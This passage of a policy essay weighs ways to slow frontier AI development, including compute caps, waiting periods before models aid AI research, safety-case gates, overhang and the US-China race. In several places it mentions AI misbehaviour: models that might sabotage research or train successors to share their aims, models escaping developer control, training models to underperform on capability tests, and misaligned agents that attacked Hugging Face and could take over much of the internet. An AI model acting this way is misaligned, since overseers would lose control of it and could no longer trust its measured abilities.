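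He is persuasive about diffuse social effects. A law written in 2023 to save particular jobs or prevent particular kinds of misinformation would very likely have aimed at the wrong ones. He is less persuasive about hacking, because governments no longer have to forecast it. By the time he spoke, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, had reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Airlines could also learn from crashes because each one left nearly all of humanity alive.

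One of Cochrane's own examples shows the difficulty with waiting for experience before regulating. He wrote that an engineered virus had almost certainly caused the Covid pandemic, and that governments should have regulated research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, but if he is right, millions of people died because governments waited to regulate a specific danger that biologists had named years earlier. Still, the history of surprises he describes is a good reason to doubt that legislators can usually name harms in time.

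### Where a strict test becomes a slowdown

Suppose a new model translates, writes software and helps chemists, and a regulator blocks it because it would also help someone make a virus. If the company needs four months to fix this, translators and programmers wait as long as they would under a four-month pause. Someone who saw only the release dates couldn't tell whether the law targeted specific problems or slowed AI progress in general.

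The two approaches differ in why they delay a model's release and in what ends the delay. Suppose a model fails a required test for biological weapons risk and engineers find a reliable fix in a week. The company can then release the model. A legislator who voted for the test because she feared biological weapons will be delighted, but one who voted for it to slow AI has lost almost all the delay she hoped for and will look for another reason to hold the model back.

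A targeted rule can still become an indefinite halt if nobody knows how to comply with it. For example, a law might require proof that a model will never escape its developer's control, which no researcher can supply. Its drafters could sincerely describe it as a rule about one danger, but it would stop frontier AI as completely as a moratorium. The same problem arises when regulators require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before work can continue. Before voting for a strict test, a legislator should ask its sponsor to describe a model that would pass and the evidence that would show it. If the sponsor can't, the legislator should treat the vote as one on a halt and weigh the drawbacks of halting.

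Automated research is harder to classify as a specific problem. Anthropic names it as a danger because it could make the other three grow faster, so the harm is very close to speed itself. A company might pass its biological and cyber tests in March and have a far more capable model by May, before evaluators had finished their reviews. A rule that limited how quickly AI could improve AI would deliberately slow progress, but its supporters could still apply the ordinary method to it. They would have to estimate how much the extra time reduces the other risks, compare that with the benefits lost to delay, and specify the conditions for raising the limit.

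## Rules that limit the pace of development directly

Some people who want slower AI accept that "slower AI" is too vague to vote on. They think a legislator can make it as exact as losses from fraud by choosing a number that an inspector can check, such as the share of a company's chips used to improve its models or the age of the models used in that research. Most of these proposals were made after the July statement, and their supporters disagree about which number to use.

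### Three kinds of limit

Leicht sorts the proposals into three types. An input limit restricts what goes into AI research, mainly compute. A safety gate stops a company from going further until its models meet a standard. A speed limit caps how much progress is allowed in a given time. He thinks a country that wants to pace AI for a long time will need all three, one after another.

Leicht says pacing differs from safety legislation because it responds to AI systems improving faster than people can deal with them, rather than to one particular risk. Congress may take longer to pass a bill than companies take to replace the models it was about, and a lot can go wrong between two quarterly reports. People who defend computer networks may still be repairing the flaws one model found when an equally good model becomes available for anyone to download. Leicht even thinks pacing could suit people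 who want AI to advance quickly, since a government frightened by runaway progress might otherwise come close to nationalising the industry.

The distinction works well for input limits, because a company could obey a cap on research compute while its security was dreadful and its models went untested. The distinction works less well for safety gates, because a standard that a model must meet before development continues is a safety law whose penalty is delay. Leicht still counts these gates as pacing, so the two categories overlap more than his warning suggests.

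Input limits are currently the most popular type. They are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg attracted attention by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to serving users. Leicht's first objection is that companies could game input limits fairly easily.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

In August, Lifland and colleagues described four ways the United States could limit the pace of AI development at its own companies. They had spent most of a week on the ideas and called them tentative, but they thought the government could already impose a basic version with almost no preparation. They would start with the simplest method and move towards better ones that are harder to run.

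The simplest such rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers. An inspector would then only have to check whether any chips were doing something else. A company could cheat by passing its research off as a friendly customer's work, or by renting chips the inspector didn't know about. It could also obey the rule but have its staff plan experiments during the pause and run them all once it ended. This would create an overhang, which is unused capacity (in this case ideas) that builds up during a slowdown and allows a jump afterwards.

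Pauses are also hard to time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most useful, and that pausing too early keeps people from learning when that is. Its author prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. Lifland and colleagues also see the pause as a stopgap, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

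Their next option is to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable.

Outside auditors with extensive access to the company's systems would check the shares. Because they would struggle to decide whether each experiment counted as safety research, they would check that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company gains little by disguising capability research as safety research if its rivals can read it. But the research would still have been done, and a strong capability result published this way would speed up every rival as well.

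A 5% share also grows with a company's stock of chips, so if the stock triples, the share triples too. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure what frontier models can do and adjust the shares when progress is too fast.

The alternative to compute shares is a minimum age for the models that do AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. An auditor can check when a model finished training much more easily than how risky it is. If a new model were capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its aims, the rule would also delay its opportunity to do so.

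A company might get around an age limit on models by continuing to train an old model and insisting that it was still the old one. Its engineers might also use a rival's newest product, if the limit covered only the models a company keeps to itself. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo distinguish rules for internal use from "uniform" rules that also cover models on sale. They think a cap on research compute is about as good as an age limit, or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would have both, because the cap slows research immediately and the age limit does more in the long run.

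### Measuring the pace

All of these rules depend on knowing what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this is true even of rules that don't mention compute, since the obvious way to break them is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute, and auditors to verify the reports, before anyone tries to enforce a particular pace.

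In the records Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log each job with the chip-hours it used, the type of work, who ran it, which model they used and what data went in. The company would separately report how much of its work for customers it later used for training, because otherwise it could improve its models through work it reported only as customer service.

They concede that their basic method couldn't withstand the cheating that a real slowdown would encourage, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute. If the 6% is also a share of total compute, a company that hid that much could do 40% more capability research than the cap allows.

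Honest records can also be misleading. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes a "distillation loophole", in which a developer uses little compute to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one and doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger one. This seriously weakens a limit on single training runs. A limit on all of a company's research compute would include the compute used for the stronger model if the company trained it, but not if the model belonged to somebody else.

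Even perfect accounts would show only the inputs to research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) treats software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, the fall from 64% to 19% of compute in Larsen and Dean's milder illustration would cut progress to about 58% of its earlier rate if labour stayed the same. If AI did all the labour, and the chips it ran on were cut in the same proportion, progress would fall to about 30% of its earlier rate. The same cap would therefore slow research more as AI took over the work, which is when the cap's supporters most want research to slow.

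Tadepalli draws a similar lesson from what has happened at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is less than half, because the company also had reason to give its faster researchers more compute. If he is right, limiting that extra compute would remove a large part of the acceleration.

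To measure the results of research, Lifland and colleagues would keep some of the tests in their capability index private. This works well against companies that want to look more capable than they are, the usual problem with AI tests so far, but a limit on capability would make companies want to look less capable. Secret questions stop a company from training a model on the answers, but not from training it to do badly. Outside testers would need access to the company's internal models and probably to its training methods too. Many people who like the idea of a speed limit haven't worked out measurement in this much detail, and one whom Mowshowitz quotes admitted having "no idea" how to do it.

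*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In Gan's main example, it still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the danger was lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research was no more than about one percentage point better. These figures come from a simplified model, and nobody knows how much a given amount of compute really improves safety. But they raise the possibility that most of the benefit of minimum safety shares comes from the safety research itself, which would weaken the case for using them to slow AI.

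### Limiting the risk itself

The pause, the compute shares and the age limit are imperfect proxies for lower risk, as the people who proposed them admit, so Goodhart's law applies to all three. A company could keep capability research at 5% of its compute and still secure its most dangerous model so poorly that any competent spy could steal it.

Their remaining option is therefore to cap risk. For example, the government might require each company to cause less than 1% existential risk (the chance of human extinction or something about as bad) per month, as estimated by several independent assessors. This limit is less strict than it sounds, since 1% a month comes to more than 11% over a year.

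This would give companies better incentives. They might agree to use algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer, because doing so would lower each company's estimated risk. A cap on compute would instead encourage them to get as much capability as possible out of each chip, safely or not.

The weakness of a risk ceiling is that it relies on estimates of existential risk, and assessors have no record of past extinctions to check those estimates against. One assessor might put a company's risk at 0.8% a month and another at 3%, and neither could prove the other wrong. A company could look for an optimistic assessor, and an official who disliked the company could look for a pessimistic one. Lifland and colleagues prefer a risk ceiling in principle, but they accept that it would hold up less well than the cruder rules under a malicious or incompetent government.

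### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay covers some of the same ground from inside a company that the rules would bind. Amodei wants frontier AI legislation to contain at least five things:

- risk assessments each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, along with public disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations they license;
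- embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access like an employee's;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding;
- pacing the frontier, which according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, means blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

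Lifland would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure that prevented secret or arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's June proposal included a much narrower power, which let an agency act only on listed violations. Lifland expects people to dispute the government's judgement calls under any procedure, because assessing these risks is still so uncertain. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

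Embedded evaluators matter to every other rule on the list. A company that writes its own risk report can leave out what it would rather not discuss, but an evaluator who can read internal messages and watch the safeguards operate might notice the omission. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Leicht doubts that even embedded evaluators could tell whether development was safe once AI systems were rapidly building their successors. If Leicht is right, evaluators need a limit on pace to do their job, and enforcing that limit depends on having evaluators to detect cheating.

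Mowshowitz agrees with much of the legal framework, including Amodei's insistence that states remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, but he disagrees about what the rules can achieve. He thinks Amodei has to believe that skilled, moderately cautious companies can make the risk acceptable, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. Mowshowitz considers even the best practice that Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate". On that view, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's standard would still leave them all moving too fast.

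### The waiting period

The speed limit, the newest of Amodei's principles, would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may help improve its successors. It would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make their chips work more efficiently. A law against any use of AI in AI research would forbid all of this.

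This is an odd kind of speed limit because it restricts one input, the models researchers may use, rather than capping progress itself. During the wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

For this reason the delay would be fairly short. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The total delay is longer than a single wait because a model that starts work late also delays its successor, which must then wait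 as well. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Gould and Bostock used a model from Lifland's organisation. Both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

The rule would need careful drafting, and *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), another LessWrong post, suggests how to do it. Developers save many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, as they train it. For each checkpoint, the company would file a hash (a short code computed from the model's exact numbers) with an auditor, who would then notice if the company later swapped in a different version. The company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. This waiting period would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

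The rule would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing and would let ideas for better algorithms pile up until the wait ended. The hash deals with swapped models, but auditors would still need Lifland's verified compute accounts to know which model each team was using.

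Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. Patel thinks that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards to stop customers from misusing a model, it certainly shouldn't trust the model to design the next one. Public use would also reveal faults the company had missed and show governments how far AI had advanced.

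Patel's condition could slow research much more than Amodei's wait, because a company that was afraid to release a model could never use it for research. It would also give that company a strong reason to release the model too soon. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before release, and let the public version refuse to do AI research. But somebody would have to check that the safeguards worked, so his rule needs a safety gate.

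Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment and lets safety and security teams use the new model immediately. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and interprets the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier.

Häggström said the offer nearly left him speechless. He optimistically assumed that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, but Gould and Bostock put the delay at only 37 days because research continues during the waits. Lifland viewed the wait more favorably, calling it "non-negligible" and good practice for a longer one.

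Anthropic has postponed its next training run by six weeks or more, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly longer. The company's other research continued in the meantime. But Parekh reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capability researchers, and has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves its protections against misuse. Those changes might reduce risk considerably.

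### The dispute over safety cases

The AI Futures Project published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* on the day Amodei's essay appeared. In it, Westover (2026) argues against relying on a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it deals with their concerns.

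Westover first supposes that auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would do direct harm. He thinks the system would still fail. A company might be close to building a dangerous model, and spies could steal its methods before it had deployed anything. The company might also wait until the last moment to stop, then find that it couldn't stop as quickly as it expected. A sudden halt would leave governments little time to negotiate. And companies would have a reason to avoid any test in which a model might misbehave, so everyone would know less about what the models could do.

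Westover says researchers don't know, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. He also worries that auditors might favour some companies or hold models back for too long.

For now he would use cruder limits. Companies might have to wait six months before using a model for AI research, or do that research without any model made after January 2026. They might also have to cut spending on research compute to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the poor security at AI companies are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Researchers could develop better ways to assess risk while the limits were in force.

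Supporters of safety gates have a good answer to his first objection, which is that a gate can apply before a company sells a model. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues for using risk assessments to block models from internal use, and prefers this to moving compute. Amodei's version goes further, because it can block training and requires security to improve along with safety. A company whose methods were easy to steal could fail the gate before it had a dangerous model.

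They can answer the second objection by pointing to the burden of proof. If nobody can make a convincing case, honest auditors will reject every case and the gate will halt development. Westover's prediction that bad cases will pass therefore assumes that auditors will give in. Independence would help them resist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts examine companies' confidential information and publish conclusions, as auditors do in many other industries. This would help more if the companies couldn't choose or dismiss the experts.

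Cruder limits, such as a six-month wait or a cap on compute, don't avoid the problem either. Somebody eventually has to decide when to lift them, and companies will press just as hard for a favourable decision. The limits postpone that decision until assessors may be better at making it. This is a strong reason to begin with a fixed wait, and I doubt many supporters of gates would object to one. But it does little to justify leaving out the tests, because a 60-day wait achieves little if nobody examines the model.

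### Slowdown measures and targeted rules

Runaway automated research is specific enough for a legislator to name. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind had already described the danger of models speeding up AI progress and leading to other powerful models that nobody has made safe. British and American government bodies were testing for the relevant abilities. Evidence that the danger has begun is mixed. IFP reported that independent tests showed no recent speedup in general AI capabilities as of August 2026, but METR's November findings about Anthropic suggest otherwise.

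One way to classify a pacing rule is to check whether it would restrict a company whose researchers never use AI in their work. Such a company can't have runaway automated research, so a rule aimed only at that problem shouldn't restrict it.

| Rule | Would it restrict this company? | What kind of rule it is |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Yes | Slowdown measure |
| Minimum compute shares, or a cap on research compute | Yes | Slowdown measure |
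| Wait or age limit for models that do AI research | No | Aimed at automated research |
| Ceiling on existential risk | Only if its work was too dangerous | Aimed at extinction, whatever the cause |
| Capability thresholds | Only if a model crossed one without adequate safeguards | Aimed at the dangers behind each threshold |

The risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators don't belong in the table, because none of them sets a pace. They would be useful under any of these rules, and also to a government that didn't want to slow AI.

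Adding a condition can turn a direct limit on pace into a targeted rule. For example, a limit on compute would be targeted if it applied only after a company crossed one of IFP's danger thresholds. The condition would also make the limit harder to enforce, since officials would have to measure the danger as well as the chips.

A waiting period aimed at a specific problem can become a general slowdown if it is long enough. In annawang's version, the wait gives people time to test the model, and it should grow if new models have faults that take longer to find. Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine months, partly to keep untrustworthy models away from research and partly to slow the whole transition to more powerful AI. A sponsor who would shorten the wait once a faster and more reliable test existed is aiming at automated research, but one who would keep it at nine months however good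 the tests became wants a general slowdown and needs to defend it as one.

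## Does delay reduce risk?

A measure that delays dangerous models may also delay the work that would make them safe, so a legislator cannot judge a bill only by how many months of delay it would add.

### Two speeds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies are 24 months from building a model that could cause a catastrophe, and that adequate safeguards are 36 months away. If nobody intervenes, the model will exist for 12 months without those safeguards.

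| Policy | Dangerous model arrives | Safeguards are ready | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Halve the speed of capability research | Month 48 | Month 36 | None |
| Halve the speed of capability research and of work on safeguards | Month 48 | Month 72 | 24 months |
| Stop both for a year | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| Work on safeguards one and a half times as fast | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |

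Suppose a dangerous model is two years away and safeguards against it are three years away, leaving one year without protection. Halving the speed of capability research alone delays the model by two years, so the safeguards arrive first. Halving the speed of safeguard work as well delays the model by the same two years but doubles the unprotected period. Whether safeguards arrive in time therefore depends on the relative speed of the two kinds of work. In this example, the factor by which capability research slows must be at least one and a half times the factor for safeguard work.

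A crude slowdown of AI progress would probably also slow some safeguards, such as alignment research, but not others, such as passing laws or stockpiling respirators.

In the worst case for delay, safety research achieves nothing and slowing down raises the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. It assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a government sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, stretching the period to 30 months. If the safety research is useless, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. Making companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because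 that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

The results are better when safety research works. Across ten versions of the model with different assumptions about that research, the minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points. The older-model rule's effect ranges from raising it by 12 points to lowering it by 36. These figures rest on guesses about safety research, but they show that two rules that use the same year of delay can move the risk in opposite directions.

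### Differential technology development

If risk depends on relative speed, a government can slow the dangerous technology, speed up the protective one, or do both. Bostrom described this idea in *Superintelligence*, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned it into a general approach to policy in *Differential technology development*. They propose looking at a set of related technologies and changing the order in which the technologies arrive to reduce a specific risk. Their model is climate policy, where governments have brought forward low-emission technologies to limit the damage from fossil fuels.

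Protective technologies can work in several ways. A safety technology changes the dangerous one, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. A defensive technology protects what the dangerous one might harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger. *Differential Technology Development* illustrates why the order of inventions matters by pointing out that there was no strong reason why ocean crossings had to come before vaccines. Had vaccines come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

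Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach can be used only if someone can foresee which technologies will raise the risk and which will lower it, and someone can change their timing. They think both are sometimes possible.

The first condition is hard to meet in AI because the same research can improve safety and speed up progress. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, partly to make models do what their users intended. The technique also helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, which set off much of the race that people now want to slow.

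On the second condition, Sandberg studied past attempts to ban technologies and found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions. Frontier AI currently needs enormous data centres, which favours a ban, but a great many people want it and several governments would have to agree. Sandberg thinks the positive half of the approach, speeding up protection, deserves more attention than it gets, partly because no ban he studied was completely effective.

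This is a more useful aim than slower AI because policymakers can use it to rank measures. Halving both speeds in the table would score badly, while a grant for vaccine research would score well even though it doesn't delay AI. Policymakers would still have to decide which danger matters, since a vaccine wouldn't protect against a model that escapes its developer's control.

### What compute limits do to the speed of progress

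In the table, a government can halve the speed of capability research by ordering it. In practice, the government would probably limit compute, and researchers disagree about how much that would slow progress.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In their model, compute improves AI directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute in this model also halves the growth rate of task length.

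One test of part of the theory used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. The length of the tasks they could complete rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts. A forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, has agents succeeding at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute keeps growing at its old rate.

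That would be a large delay from a slowdown nobody had ordered. But the forecast assumes that progress in algorithms is limited by compute and never by the supply of researchers. That assumption rules out a runaway acceleration driven by AI doing the research, the danger most pacing rules are meant to prevent. METR's disputed finding that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that the assumption still holds.

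Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, reached a less encouraging conclusion about caps in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 improvements to training methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. About half could still have been developed under a cap that limited researchers to eight top-end chips, or to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed almost no operations to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation.

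His estimates leave out failed experiments, so the true requirements may have been higher, though researchers under a cap would waste less compute. The compute behind the more demanding improvements was growing by a factor of about two and a half each year. He thought that by 2028 even a cap that allowed a thousand top-end chips might begin to slow this kind of research.

The two studies are compatible. A cap on training compute could slow AI a good deal by preventing larger training runs, but researchers would keep finding better algorithms, which would gradually undo the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a government caps training at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model would need today. The cap would block such a model for about two years at the slow end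 of that range and about seven months at the fast end.

Limiting the share of compute that goes to research has a similar weakness if companies keep buying chips. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), halving that share from 50% to 25% stretches the 18-month period to only 22 months. Gan assumes that a company must quadruple its research compute to double its research speed, so halving the compute slows research by less than a third. The company's chip stock also doubles every six months, which soon makes up for the smaller share.

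### Overhang

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they will be able to move much faster when it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how countries might restrain AI, assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a two-year halt developers would have 16 times as much compute as when they stopped. Under the same assumptions, their research would run four times as fast. Ideas can also accumulate during a halt, as can money from investors waiting for it to end.

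An overhang can cancel much of a delay. By the formulas in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period would postpone its end by only about five months, because developers would then make the same progress in about 11 months instead of 18. People who wanted an extra year to study very capable models would have less time with them than if nobody had paused.

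It is harder to say whether this makes people less safe. In the same model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Developers wait while their AI systems are fairly harmless, then move quickly through the capability levels at which simply having such a system is dangerous. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk because the systems that exist during the pause are already dangerous.

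This favourable result depends on assuming that a jump to a more capable model is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang think a faster jump is more dangerous, because testers have less time to notice a problem before the next model arrives. The AI Futures Project has warned that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

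Governments can reduce an overhang by controlling how the pause ends, for example with a cap that rises gradually. They can also limit chip production, or let companies use chips to serve customers and do safety research during the pause. Allowing these uses preserves more of AI's benefits but leaves the chips available for capability research when the rule lapses. In the models, companies buy chips at the same rate whatever the law. But a company that expected a ten-year pause would probably buy fewer, so a short pause with a fixed end date may create the most overhang per month of delay.

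### Slowing only one developer

A slowdown that binds only one company has a much smaller effect than one that binds them all. Gan models three equally careful companies racing for a commercial prize, each spending half its compute on capability research. The race takes 18 months, with the same assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would cut this research to almost nothing, lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

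If one company cuts its research by as much as under the common rule and the other two respond as they like, those two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe drops to 57%, an improvement about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Gan finds that rivals might even speed up if the prize were smaller relative to what each company would be worth without it.

In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, which is a substantial reduction. But all three companies in the model are equally careful. If the one that slowed down were the most careful, the slowdown would remove the safest research and leave the rest, so the benefit would be smaller than Gan's figure.

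Racing can also undo part of the benefit of better safeguards. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up internal safety controls and outside audits. It doesn't limit speed. Gan considers a scenario in which every company raises its safety research from 5% of compute to 25%. Because the danger is lower, the companies also raise capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, taking the extra compute from what had been serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule on speed with the same share of compute for safety.

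These percentages depend on assumptions about how much companies value winning, and many researchers consider the starting risk far too high. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but there is much less risk to remove. Even so, speeding up safeguards can cause companies to speed up capability research as well. In the two-speed table, the dangerous model might arrive before month 24 if a government paid for faster work on safeguards.

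### Whether early or late delay is worth more

Amodei rejected the 2023 pause because researchers had no models worth studying, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". In the two-speed model, his argument implies that a later halt could be shorter. Suppose work on safeguards goes three times as fast once researchers have a model that is almost dangerous. Closing the 12-month gap would then require halting capability research for 12 months if the halt began today, but only four if it began just before the dangerous model arrived.

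That difference matters a lot if the leading developers can delay for only a limited number of months before somebody overtakes them. A government that used up those months in 2023 would have none left when each month of delay was three times as valuable.

It is hard to know when "just before" is. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Other forecasters would expect such dangers months or years later. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, half the gain in capability and three-quarters of the danger come in the last 3 of the 18 months. A government that planned to stop at the last moment could easily stop too late.

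In the same model, pausing works best early in that period. What researchers learn about safety early on protects people from every later AI system, and the current system is still fairly safe while they learn. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The pause becomes less valuable with each month of delay, and one that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good.

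Amodei's argument for waiting until there are better models to study changes this result only slightly. In the case most favourable to waiting, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then. The best time to pause is then after about nine months, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

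In this model, though, an early pause is one that begins when AI can already automate software engineering. 2023 was well before that point, so the model offers no evidence about a pause then. The model supports Amodei's view that delay has become more valuable since 2023, but it counts against the conclusion that it is safe to keep waiting for a better moment.

People who wanted to start earlier can also reply that governments can't improvise the registers, inspectors and treaties that a slowdown needs. Sandberg describes the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people rarely know enough about a technology to want to control it when controlling it would be easiest. *The Closing Window* gives a technical reason for hurrying. If algorithms keep improving until someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip, governments will no longer be able to prevent such training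 by monitoring data centres.

This is a strong argument for preparing early to slow AI, but a weaker one for slowing it early, since a government can register chips while companies use them at full speed. Still, institutions also learn by doing their jobs. A regulator that had never delayed a model might back down the first time a large company objected, and a company that had never waited might discover in an emergency that half its research depended on the model it had promised not to use. Small early delays, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, can be worthwhile as practice even if they gain almost no time.

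### Whether slowing America gives China the lead

An American slowdown might let Chinese developers build a dangerous model first. How soon that could happen depends partly on how far behind they are. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at four to eight months.

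tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that governments should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data, and what they get from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training on another model's answers). The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs have used thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models.

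Lifland and colleagues argue that this dependence means a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American algorithms to steal. They estimate that American companies lead by four to eight months, and that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. At their usual speed, Chinese developers would catch up in four to eight months, so the estimate of a year implies that their progress would fall to roughly a third to two-thirds of that speed.

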